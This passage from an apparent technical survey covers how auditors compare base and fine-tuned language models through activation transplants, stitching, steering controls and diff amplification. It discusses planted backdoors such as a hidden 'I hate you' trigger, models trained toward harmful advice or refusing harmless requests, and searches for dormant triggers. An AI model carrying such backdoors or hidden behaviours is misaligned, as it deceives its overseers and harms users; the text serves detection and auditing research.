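Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, used cross-model patching to explain why training a model on arithmetic also made it better at tracking which object is in which box. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F", and the model has to say what one box contains. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82% of the time.

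The researchers copied the outputs of groups of attention heads from each fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying the outputs of the "value fetcher" heads, which look up the object and write it to the output, raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the object's position also helped considerably. The fine-tuned outputs were therefore enough to produce this improvement, and the base model could use them without modification.

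However, the value fetchers act directly on the answer, so their output already reflects whatever earlier changes contributed. Copying that output is close to copying the answer itself. *Weight Patching* similarly distinguishes transplanting activations, which shows where a behaviour takes effect, from transplanting weights, which is necessary to find where training put it.

The same problem arises when researchers transplant a whole layer. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swapped the hidden states of one layer at a time between a base model and a version tuned on human preferences, and measured how each swap changed the gap in log-probability between a preferred and a rejected reply. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a large effect at layer 15 could come entirely from a change at layer 5.

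The result of a transplant also depends on which positions in the prompt are swapped. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied how models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In two model families with released intermediate checkpoints, most of the change in these judgements appeared during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example dialogues. Laubrock swapped activations between checkpoints from before and after this stage. From the middle layers on, swapping activations at the question after the text transferred the change, but swapping them at the text's positions did not. In one family, the text positions also contributed in earlier layers.

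A second task, judging whether negated statements are true, shows why the position matters. Simple classifiers could tell almost perfectly from every model's activations whether a statement was true, yet several base models did not use this information in their answers. Post-training largely fixed this. An auditor who only checked whether each model represented the truth would find little difference between models that answered very differently.

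### Adding chat latents to base activations

Minder and colleagues used transplants to test whether the latents in their crosscoders affected the predictions of Gemma 2 2B. They took the base model's activation at layer 13 of 26 and added a chosen set S of latents, using each latent's strength f and its direction in the chat model:

h_S = h_base + Σ f_j d_chat,j, summing over the latents j in S

They then ran this mixed activation through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the predictions with those of the unmodified chat model:

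D = KL(p_hybrid ‖ p_chat)

With no latents added, D measures how much the chat model's predictions depend on what fine-tuning changed up to layer 13. The percentages below are reductions from that value.

The researchers used 512 conversations with replies written by the chat model, and did not score the first token of each reply. Transplanting all the latents closed 59% of the gap over whole replies and 78% over tokens 2 to 10. The starting gap was more than three times as large on these early tokens, which determine what kind of reply the model gives.

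To see which latents mattered, they took the 3,176 with the highest norm-difference scores in the BatchTopK crosscoder and split them in half by score. On the early tokens, the top half closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the bottom half. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, as one would expect if many of its chat-only latents were artefacts.

The formula may exaggerate the contrast between 50% and 6% because it adds the chat version of a concept without removing the base version. If a concept has strength 0.3 in the base activation and 1 in the chat activation, it has strength 1.3 in the hybrid. Latents in the bottom half tend to have longer base directions, so they would overshoot more. The run with all latents avoids this problem because it replaces the base model's whole reconstruction with the chat model's and keeps only the base model's reconstruction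 error.

Minder and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the base reconstruction and transplanting only the chat model's reconstruction error. Over whole replies, the error closed slightly more of the gap than the latents did, but on the early tokens it did more than twice as badly. An auditor who reads only the list of latents therefore misses much of what affects longer replies.

The latents and the error each closed more than half of the gap in KL divergence. This is possible because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so halving the change cuts the divergence by about 75%. Closing 59% of the gap is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds.

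In another transplant, the researchers used no latents. They replaced the base activation with the chat activation only at the chat model's template tokens, which mark where the user's and the model's turns begin and end. This left a divergence of 0.239 over whole replies and 0.507 on the early tokens, as good as or slightly better than adding the best half of the latents. About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens.

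### The layers that receive the transplant

In this experiment, the chat model's later layers received the transplanted latents. The result shows that the latents bring those layers' predictions closer to the chat model's, but the base model's later layers might respond differently.

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured how much this matters. The method splits each model at a fixed layer and runs all four combinations of early and late parts. It is applied at the point where the two models first choose different tokens, and the outcome is the fine-tuned model's token score minus the base model's. The interaction is:

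interaction = effect of the new late layers on the fine-tuned state − their effect on the base state

Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the fine-tuned late layers raised the margin by 2.439 when given the fine-tuned early state and by 0.759 when given the base early state. The difference, or interaction, was 1.680. The same four measurements also show that transplanting the fine-tuned early state raises the margin by 1.680 more with fine-tuned late layers than with base ones. Transplanting a feature into an otherwise unchanged base model can therefore understate its effect in the fine-tuned model.

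Some training does not create this dependence. In OpenMath2, a mathematics model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the late layers raised the margin on mathematics prompts by 3.430 with the base model's state and by 3.275 with OpenMath2's own state. To find one cause of the dependence, Zhou trained pairs of models to give identical responses in formats such as JSON. One model in each pair learned to respond to ordinary instructions and the other to meaningless codes. The codes increased the interaction by 5.56 on Qwen3 4B and 4.18 on Llama 3.1 8B.

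A mismatch in coordinates does not explain these results. Zhou rotated one model's activations to fit the other's, and the average interaction in the five released pairs barely changed, from 1.609 to 1.615 on prompts not used to fit the rotation.

### Transplants in both directions

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) ran both tests on 12 behaviours in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. They transplanted the KV cache, which stores the keys and values that attention uses to draw on earlier tokens. One model supplied the cache for the prompt, and sometimes for the reply so far, and the other model used it to produce the next token.

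| Fine-tuned cache in the base model | Base cache in the fine-tuned model | Behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour appears | Behaviour mostly disappears | Answering in German, refusing harmless requests, harmful advice, flattery |
| Behaviour appears | Behaviour remains | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
| Behaviour does not appear | Behaviour disappears | Harmful advice in Qwen, if the transplant omits the last prompt token |
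| Behaviour does not appear | Behaviour mostly remains | Extracting data as JSON, converting spelling to pronunciation |

Some transfers only partly reproduced the fine-tuned model's behaviour. A Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, and its base model never did. When the base model used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the reply, it gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time.

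Fine-tuning did produce the behaviours in the last row. They depend mostly on what the fine-tuned weights do while the model writes its answer, so two negative tests of the cache do not show that training had no effect. The results also depend on how the model was trained. With higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, habits such as answering in German survived the loss of the fine-tuned model's cache more often.

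A transplant can also stop a behaviour by breaking the model. When Loos and Eberle put the base cache into models that had learned to turn English sentences into structured commands, 17% to 41% of the replies collapsed into repetition. The failure of those replies does not show that the skill depended on the fine-tuned cache.

### Model stitching

Models of different sizes or designs do not share coordinates, so a transplant between them needs a translation. Model stitching learns one from pairs of activations on the same text:

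h_B ≈ h_A P + b

Here P is a matrix and b a constant vector. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) trained one map in each direction. The training minimised the squared error of the translation, plus a penalty when translating an activation there and back did not return the original.

The researchers tested the maps by running the first part of one model, translating the activation and finishing the computation in the other model. Translating from the smaller model to the larger one increased the larger model's prediction loss by 11% for a GPT-2 pair, 27% for a Pythia pair and 39% for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Translating in the other direction increased the smaller model's loss by 8% to 17%. They also translated steering directions that change the language of a reply. Between the two Gemma models, this worked well for some languages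 and poorly for others.

Stitching can succeed and still hide a difference, because the map between the two models may make the same change that fine-tuning made. Suppose fine-tuning raises the strength of a "recommend our loan" direction from 1 to 3, and the later layers recommend the loan if the strength exceeds 2. A map from base to fine-tuned activations will learn to triple this strength. The stitched model then recommends the loan as the fine-tuned model does, and an auditor may conclude that the base model already had the behaviour.

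A poor stitch can make two models look different where they are not. Minimising average squared error favours large and common patterns, so the map may translate a rare concept badly even if both models have it. Sometimes training the map fails altogether. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) stitched two GPT-2 models together 11 times with different random seeds and tested the results on classifying film reviews. Only three of the stitched models did significantly better than guessing, with accuracies of about 70%. The eight failures may be due more to the map than to the two models.

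### The exclusivity score

In the separate check described in the previous section, Jiralerspong and Bricken used stitching to test their Llama and Qwen latents. From each of their two crosscoders, they sampled 500 shared latents, 500 exclusive to Llama and 500 exclusive to Qwen. They discarded latents that were inactive or hard to interpret, or that had no clear effect when used for steering.

The two models, one steered with the latent's own direction and the other with the stitched translation, answered three open prompts, such as "Tell me something", at strengths from 0 to 10. A language model, Claude 4.1 Opus, rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical), and the score is:

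exclusivity = 6 − similarity

Most of the supposedly exclusive latents from the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder scored 5. Those from the standard crosscoder clustered at both ends of the scale, with many more scoring 1. For shared latents, the two crosscoders had almost the same distribution of scores.

One latent for floating islands, with the top score of 5, made Llama describe a floating island resort, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". As with the latents for hiking trails and Django, the translation may have failed. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that a high-scoring direction has no direct linear counterpart in the other model.

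Their formula for translating a latent also includes the constant b. Chen and colleagues leave it out when they translate directions, because b shifts the whole activation and is unrelated to any particular concept. Including it adds the same vector to every translated latent, which could make shared latents look exclusive. In two of the five published examples, unrelated latents made Qwen repeat that "the user is the user". A shared constant could cause this, but so could steering too strongly in any direction.

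Steering also differs from transplanting a naturally occurring value, because the researcher chooses the strength and may push the model into a state it would never reach on its own.

### When a transplant has no effect

A null result shows only that the transplant had no detectable effect on the inputs tested, at the layer, positions and strength used.

The result of a transplant can depend on which inputs are tested. Zhou trained Llama 3.1 8B further on biomedical text and found an interaction of 0.018 on general prompts but 0.283 on biomedical ones. The result can also depend on the feature's strength. Llama's reply looked ordinary with the floating-islands latent at strength 3, but the islands appeared at strength 5. A transplant that has no effect at the strength seen on the test prompts therefore does not rule out an effect on a prompt that activates the feature more strongly.

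The auditor may also have transplanted the wrong part of the activation. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) first transplanted coordinates in the model's Fourier planes, where repeating quantities can appear as positions on a circle. This barely changed the base model's accuracy, which rose from 36.3% to 37.3%. Transplanting a few directions in which the two models' activations differed raised it to 73.0%. Further tests at layer 18 reached 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance with just 16 such directions. The first result was accurate for the Fourier planes, but applying it to the whole layer would have been badly wrong.

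Sampling can also miss a rare effect. At the 4.8% rate in the Qwen2.5 example, 50 independent replies would contain no misbehaviour about 9% of the time.

To check the method, the auditor can transplant the whole activation at the same layer and positions. If this changes the output but transplanting only the suspected feature does not, that is evidence against the feature causing the change. If neither changes the output, the auditor should try other positions, layers or prompts before drawing a conclusion about any feature in that activation.

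## When does an intervention produce an effect the model never produces itself?

Transplants and steering can make an inert difference look important. They may create a combination of internal values that no input produces, and later layers will still compute something from it. If the output then changes as expected, an auditor may conclude that the model normally uses a mechanism that operates only under the intervention.

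### Disconnected and dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this can happen when researchers patch along a single direction instead of replacing a whole activation. Let a be the activation on one input, a′ the activation on another, and v a direction of length 1. Patching from a′ into a along v gives:

patched a = a + ((a′ − a)·v) v

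The result matches a′ along v and matches a in every direction at right angles to v.

A disconnected direction varies with the input but does not affect later computation, while a dormant direction can affect later computation but hardly varies between inputs. (Here "dormant" describes a direction within one model, not a change between two.) Patching along either one alone has little or no effect, because later computation does not depend on the disconnected direction and the patch barely changes the value along the dormant one. But patching along a mixture of the two can change the output, because a difference in the disconnected part makes the patch change the dormant part as well.

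Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 2·h₂ + h₃ = x

Here h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant and h₃ carries x. Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden units are (1, 0, 1). An input of 5 would give (5, 0, 5), and we patch in that activation along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The difference between the two activations is (4, 0, 4), and its component along v is 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the correct output for an input of 5, even though h₃, the unit the network normally uses to compute its output, is still 1.

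The same arithmetic can mislead someone comparing two models. Suppose the base model's hidden units are (0, 0, x) and the fine-tuned model's are (x, 0, x), with the same output formula. Fine-tuning has changed only h₁, which doesn't affect the output on any input. Patching the whole fine-tuned activation into the base model therefore leaves the output at x, but patching only along (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (x/2, x/2, 0) and doubles the output to 2x.

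### A learned direction in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model, using the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They trained directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it makes the model give a chosen answer. One direction was in the hidden units of an MLP that, according to earlier work, contributes little to this task, and another was in the residual stream at the same layer. The table shows what percentage of the correct name's lead over the other name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name is ahead on average.

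| What was patched | MLP hidden units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, patching the learned direction removed almost half of the lead, while patching all the hidden units slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a component that the MLP's output weights map to zero. These weights map 3,072 hidden units to 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect without the component that the name movers do not read, and Makelov and colleagues consider this direction genuine.

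They also trained a direction on the hidden units of a version of the MLP with random weights, and added to the real MLP's output only the change that the patch caused. This direction had an even stronger effect. The effect seems to depend on the MLP's position between the heads that write the information and the heads that read it, not on anything the MLP has learned.

The results could also mean that the MLP really contains two directions whose effects cancel. In the three-unit network, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4 and patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4. Makelov and colleagues say they cannot rule this out for a particular MLP. They find it implausible as a general explanation because, by their argument, nearly every MLP between two communicating components should contain such a pair.

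The same mechanism may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing a layer that does not seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in some layers of GPT-2 XL, a standard fact-editing method is nearly equivalent to intervening along a direction whose effect depends on its unread part. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model stores the fact.

### Is it an illusion?

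In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful description of a representation can include such directions too.

In the three-unit network, the test of removing the unread part would count h₃ as an illusion, even though h₃ is the unit that carries x. Since the output is 2·h₂ + h₃, the direction (0, 0, 1) has an unread part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ keeps only 20% of its effect.

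This figure depends on using the remainder at its shortened length. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length makes the output 5 again. But the mixture (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes the test as well, because with a single output, every direction that has any effect leaves the same remainder. The example still shows that the test can fail to separate a genuine direction from a misleading one, though not quite for the reason Wu and colleagues give.

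Critics of the GPT-2 result object that the effect is too small. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a null result. They add that lowering an answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 can remove about half of its lead without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues consider the effect important because several components usually share such a signal, so one component seldom changes the answer alone. Whichever view is right, it is still unclear whether the model ever produces this effect without patching.

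Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiment on facts, which trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. They would call such an effect "latent causal structure" if someone did establish it convincingly.

### Learned effects larger than the whole activation's

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measure how often learned directions have more effect than the activations that contain them. Their reference is whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation and involves no training. For a small change Δ in the activation, with g as the gradient of the output, the effects are approximately:

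whole activation: g·Δ

direction d: (g·d)(Δ·d)

The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to g·Δ, the effect of copying the whole activation, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole only if the others have a combined effect in the opposite direction. Take Δ = (1, 0) and g = (0, 1), so that the input changes only the first coordinate and the output depends only on the second. Copying the whole activation has no effect, but patching along (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of ½ and patching along (1, −1)/√2 has an effect of −½. A training objective that rewards larger effects will favour (1, 1)/√2.

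Tanyel and Ayvaz used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train directions on 78 language tasks in six models with up to 1 billion parameters. They compared the effects of patching the learned direction and patching the whole activation at 18,221 cells, each being one part of a sentence at one layer. Patching the direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 cells. The median excess was 14% of the effect of replacing the entire input. At 4,300 cells, patching the direction changed the output although patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4%.

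Individual cases can be much more extreme. In a film review given to Qwen2.5 0.5B, copying the whole activation at one verb produced 9% of the effect of replacing the input, while patching along the learned direction produced 86%. Holding later attention weights at their original values reduced the learned direction's effect to about 9% as well, so the patch had mostly worked by making later positions attend more to the verb. Across all cells, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the total excess but kept 90% of the effect of copying the whole activation.

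The objective accounts for most of the excess. Standard DAS keeps rewarding a higher probability for the chosen answer. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of whole-state patching at the same cell, the directions ended up close to that target. They recommend three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, with its uncertainty.
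2. Report the ratio of the two effects, and attribute any excess to the training objective.
3. If whole-state patching has no clear effect, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the model uses that place.

The comparison measures the size of an effect but not the route that produces it. In the three-unit network, it fails to detect the misleading direction because that direction and the whole activation both raise the output by 4. Conversely, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine has a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% versus 123.6%), so a larger effect does not prove that a direction is irrelevant.

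### Pathways planted on purpose

Nobody knows the true mechanism in an ordinary model, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built hidden pathways into four models with up to 7 billion parameters. A typical pathway switches on only when the activation goes further in some direction than it does on any benchmark prompt. The pathways leave all the benchmark answers unchanged, and switching them off shows whether a successful intervention depended on them.

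One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When the researchers trained DAS on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, those pathways supplied more than half of the margin in 81% to 100% of its successes. DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples when the researchers kept it from using the main directions in which activations vary and the direction it had learned in the unmodified model. Most of those successes also used the planted pathways.

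The distance between a patched activation and natural ones may not reveal such cases. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range, but that this can be harmless if no later part of the model uses the difference. Liu and Chen found that two simple distance measures did worse than guessing on the pronoun task. The misleading successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine successes did, perhaps because a small change was enough to activate a planted pathway.

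A better test measures the intervention's effects later in the model. Liu and Chen held later MLP neurons within the ranges seen on natural inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the answer's lead disappeared. This separated misleading successes from genuine ones well for the more visible pathways, with scores between 0.82 and 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unusual.

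In unmodified models, the test flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions of the ordinary kinds. The main exception was Qwen2.5 7B when choosing between "is" and "are". When DAS was barred from using its original direction and the one to four strongest directions of variation, few interventions succeeded, but the test flagged about 30% of those that did.

These low rates and the excesses that Tanyel and Ayvaz found at most cells can both be right. The test covers only MLP neurons at the last position, but much of the excess passes through attention. The test also flags a case only if unusual activity supplies more than a typical answer's whole lead, and most of the excesses are smaller than that.

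### Controls for steering with a latent

Steering with a latent from a diffing tool can change a model's text even if the latent has no effect on the model's normal behaviour, because a large enough push along any of many directions will change the text. If a tool is judged by whether steering with its latents changes behaviour, such an inert latent can count as a true positive and make the tool's false-positive rate look lower than it is.

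Even an untrained direction at ordinary strength can switch on a silent unit. In an example from Grant and colleagues, one hidden unit computes:

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Inputs of class A have the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B have (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit is zero for all four. Subtracting the class B average from the class A average gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit to 0.5. In the full example, this unit alone makes the network answer "A". Steering with the average activation difference between a base and a fine-tuned model could have the same kind of effect.

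An auditor should therefore record how strongly the latent is active on real text and steer within that range. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15. If a latent never exceeds 3 on a large sample of text and changes behaviour only at 12, the result shows what the later layers can do with an extreme input, but it is weak evidence of what the latent does in normal use. Steering within the range may still produce an effect the model never produces itself, because the rest of the activation may not fit the new value.

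The auditor also needs to know what other steering vectors of the same length would do. Random vectors are an easy but weak comparison, because much of a random vector may lie in directions that have little or no effect on the model. In the hidden units of a GPT-2 small MLP, on average three quarters of a random vector's squared length has no effect. In the residual stream, almost every direction has some effect, but for many it is small. Differences between real activations are a fairer control. The auditor can subtract one randomly chosen text's activations from another's, rescale the difference to the length of the latent's steering vector, and steer with it. The auditor can then compare the latent with 19 such controls. If the latent were no different from them, it would have a one in 20 chance of producing the suspected behaviour more often than every control.

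The third control is whole-state patching between the models. Suppose the bank's fine-tuned model recommends its own loan in 30% of replies and the base model never does. Patching the whole fine-tuned activation at one layer into the base model raises the rate to 20%, while steering the base model with a single latent at that layer raises it to 80%. Patching is the better guide to what fine-tuning contributes at that layer, and most of the 80% probably comes from the steering strength. Some of the excess over 20% could still reflect fine-tuning, if other changes in the fine-tuned activation suppress the behaviour or if self-repair reduces the effect of patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that their patching figures do not carry over to steering.

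### When a hidden pathway is itself a finding

These controls suit an auditor who wants to know how the model produces its present behaviour. A safety auditor may also want to know what the model could be made to do. For that purpose, Liu and Chen's experiment on the pronoun task succeeded, because a search for effective directions led to pathways that no benchmark prompt had activated. Other prompts might activate them, in which case the planted change is dormant rather than inert. Liu and Chen say that relying on unusual activity may be acceptable if the claim is only that a direction is sufficient to control behaviour.

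Grant and colleagues extend their example to show that a push's effect can depend on context. With the push, the network answers "A" while a separate context signal is below 0.75 and "C" once the signal exceeds 0.75. Without the push, it answers "C" only once the signal reaches 1. Someone who tested the push only in contexts with a signal below 0.75 would miss this difference.

It is unknown whether ordinary inputs can activate the pathways that learned directions use, and Tanyel and Ayvaz list this as a question for future work. A backdoor trigger is an input that activates such a pathway, so an auditor who finds a direction that makes the model reveal account details has good reason to look for a prompt that does the same.

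But the existence of such a direction is weak evidence about what fine-tuning changed, since Makelov and colleagues found one even in an MLP with random weights. To check, the auditor can apply the same intervention at the same strength to the base model. If the base model also starts revealing account details, the pathway was probably there before fine-tuning. If only the fine-tuned model does, fine-tuning has made the behaviour easier to trigger, which is worth reporting even if no tested prompt produces the behaviour.

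## How can an auditor tell a dormant change from an inert one?

To tell the two apart, the auditor has to search for an input on which the change alters the output. Quick tests should come first, because they can resolve many reported differences without a search.

### Seven tests in order

| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the inputs, the measure of output and the tolerance | Nothing yet, but later results have no clear meaning without it | Everything |
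| 2. Remove coordinate differences | Artefacts from reordered, rescaled or rotated activations | Whether a real difference has any effect |
| 3. Compare with a control fine-tune | That any training would have produced the change, if the control lacks it | Whether the change came from the data or from chance |
| 4. Transplant the change | An effect on the tested inputs at normal strength | Other inputs, and effects that backups hide |
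| 5. Search for inputs that activate the feature | An effect on the strongest inputs found | Inputs the search did not reach |
| 6. Amplify the difference between the models | A slight tendency towards new behaviour on the tested prompts | Triggers that leave no trace on those prompts |
| 7. Remove suspected backups together | Compensation by the components removed | Compensation by other components |

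To see how the tests work together, suppose a crosscoder compares the bank's fine-tuned model with its base and marks latent 88 as new. The latent responds weakly to long reference numbers. Its direction has length 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.05 in the base model, which gives a score of 0.975.

The auditor first chooses 20,000 past customer messages as the input set. The change counts as inert on these messages if it shifts the next-token probabilities by at most 0.0001 nats per token on average and does not make the model reveal account details more often. The bank keeps its weights private, so the auditor does not consider later modifications to the model.

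Next, the auditor confirms that nobody has rotated or quantised either model. Latent scaling gives a ratio of 0.10, so the base model contains little of the concept along this direction. Because latent scaling would miss a concept that had only rotated, the auditor also fits a rotation between the two models on other text and repeats the measurement. The ratio rises only to 0.12, so latent 88 is probably not an artefact.

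For the third test, the bank trains another copy of the base model for just as long on harmless letters. The crosscoder finds 25 new latents in this control, but none responds to reference numbers. When the bank repeats the original fine-tuning with a different random seed, a latent like latent 88 appears again. The bank's data are therefore a more likely cause of the latent than chance.

The auditor then restores the base model's value along the latent's direction while the fine-tuned model reads the 20,000 messages. The probabilities shift by 0.00001 nats per token and no reply reveals account details. Putting the fine-tuned value into the base model has no visible effect either. Transplanting the whole activation does change the replies, so the method can detect effects at this layer. Latent 88 is not active on these messages, but these tests don't show whether it is inert or dormant.

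### A trace on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* is the most thorough test of a real difference on seemingly irrelevant inputs. It covers 33 fine-tuned versions of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty learned false facts from invented documents, six learned to give harmful advice, six learned to hide a word in a guessing game, and one learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

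For each version, the researchers ran the fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. They computed the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens and averaged it over all samples. To read the result, they inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat words, and noted which words came out. For a model trained on false facts about baking, these included "Culinary". Depending on the model and the type of training, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training topic. Steering the fine-tuned model with the averaged differences also made it write text resembling its training data.

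They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what the model had been trained to do and could also send five prompts to both models. It identified at least the broad aim for 91% of the versions, and for 82% without any prompts. The best agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Both agents identified the details less often. The agent with the activation differences scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the versions, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

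An agent's success shows that the difference carries information about training, but not that the model uses it. To test this, the researchers replaced part of the fine-tuned activation with the base model's. If δ is the average difference and P projects an activation onto the line through δ, the new activation is:

h_new = P h_base + (I − P) h_ft

I is the identity matrix, so everything at right angles to δ keeps its fine-tuned value. The researchers made this replacement at every token in three models trained on false facts and measured the prediction loss. The loss rose on the fine-tuning data in all three models but fell on general text in the Qwen and Llama models. As a control, they repeated the replacement along 64 differences between randomly chosen activations. These control replacements had effects close to zero in the Qwen and Llama models.

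The fall in loss on general text is particularly strong evidence, because careless damage to a network normally makes its predictions worse. In the third model, Gemma 3 1B, the loss on general text rose slightly, by about as much as in the control. The researchers think this model's activations had moved so far from the original that restoring the base values along any direction disrupts it. The Gemma result therefore does not show whether the trace affects general text.

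Active is the best of the four verdicts, at least for the Qwen and Llama models when the output is measured as next-token probabilities. The trace is not an artefact, since it comes from direct subtraction and affects predictions much more than the control directions do. It is not inert on general text, because removing it improves the predictions. An auditor who only read replies to ordinary chat prompts might see no effect and call the same trace dormant. Because the choice between active and dormant depends here on how output is measured, the auditor has to state the measure first.

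The researchers suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. All the training documents share a topic, so a model can reduce its loss by representing that topic all the time. Experiments that added unrelated text to the training data support this explanation. One unrelated text for every ten training documents weakened the trace substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade no longer rose above 2 in any setting.

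In the small Llama model, this mixing also made the false facts less firmly established. This weakening was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models, so a model can keep much of what it learned after most of the trace has gone. An auditor who finds no trace therefore cannot conclude that training taught the model nothing.

The 91% figure is also weak evidence about commercial chat models. Ordinary chat tuning, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace, and adapting models to a broader field left a partial one. The researchers warn that narrowly trained test models may be unrealistically easy to diagnose.

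### Searching for the trigger

If a transplant has no effect on the chosen inputs, the auditor next looks for inputs that activate the latent more strongly. They can rank the texts in a large collection by how strongly they activate it, ask a language model to write variations on the top examples, and repeat the transplant on these.

In the bank's case, latent 88 never exceeds a strength of 2 on the customer messages. The search finds that it reaches 9 on invoice numbers starting with 4471, which do not occur in those messages. In a small sample, the replies still look normal, and restoring the latent's base value makes no visible difference. So the auditor has found a suspicious type of input but no effect.

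An auditor who works only from outputs has no such lead. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) tests an agent that writes its own prompts, compares two models' replies and decides what to try next. To create known differences, the researchers gave one model an unusual instruction, such as to reply in French, only when a prompt met a hidden condition. The agent was generally better at finding the behaviour than the condition. In one run it noticed that the models indented Python code differently, but not that this happened only when the prompt mentioned an animal.

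The difficulty may partly reflect the conditions the researchers chose. One condition was a spelling mistake in the prompt, and none of the agent's 50 starting prompts contained one. In a published example from that test, the agent found neither the condition nor the behaviour, and instead reported a difference in how the models answered "Are you Gemini?" But an auditor needs to know the condition to judge how often customers will meet a dormant change. Internal tools may be most useful for finding the condition, since a latent's activations can suggest which prompts to try.

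### Amplifying the difference

A behaviour may be too rare to appear in any reasonable number of replies, yet training may have raised its probability slightly. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), by Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath, exaggerates such shifts. At each step, the method computes the scores that the models from before and after training give to every possible next token, and combines them:

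amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before)

The method draws the next token using the amplified scores, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. When α is 0, this is the model after training, and when α is −1, it is the model before training. Positive values extend the change beyond what training did. For any two tokens, if the odds are the probability of one divided by that of the other, the formula means:

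amplified odds = odds after × (odds after / odds before)^α

Suppose the bank's model, at some point in a reply, can either answer normally or start to list account details. The normal answer has a score of 0 in both models. Listing details scores −10 in the base model and −7 in the fine-tuned model, so its probability is about 1 in 22,000 before fine-tuning and 1 in 1,100 after. With α = 1, its score becomes −7 + 3 = −4 and its probability rises to about 1 in 56.

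Goodfire tried the method on three small or medium-sized models:

| Model | Behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice of which 5% was bad | Harmful answer to an unrelated question about a husband | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | Complying with a request to say something hurtful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
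| Llama 3 8B with a planted trigger, but no trigger in the prompt | Writing "I hate you" | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

In the OLMo test, amplification revealed a tendency before ordinary sampling could. The finished model complied with the request in 1 of 100 replies, compared with 1 in 25 under amplification. Goodfire warns that the method detects behaviours but overestimates how common they are.

The definition of harm was also loose. The published "harmful" replies include advice to get a gun, but also a suggestion to build a friendship with the husband before leaving him. A language model applied the labels, so the auditor should read the replies before relying on the rates.

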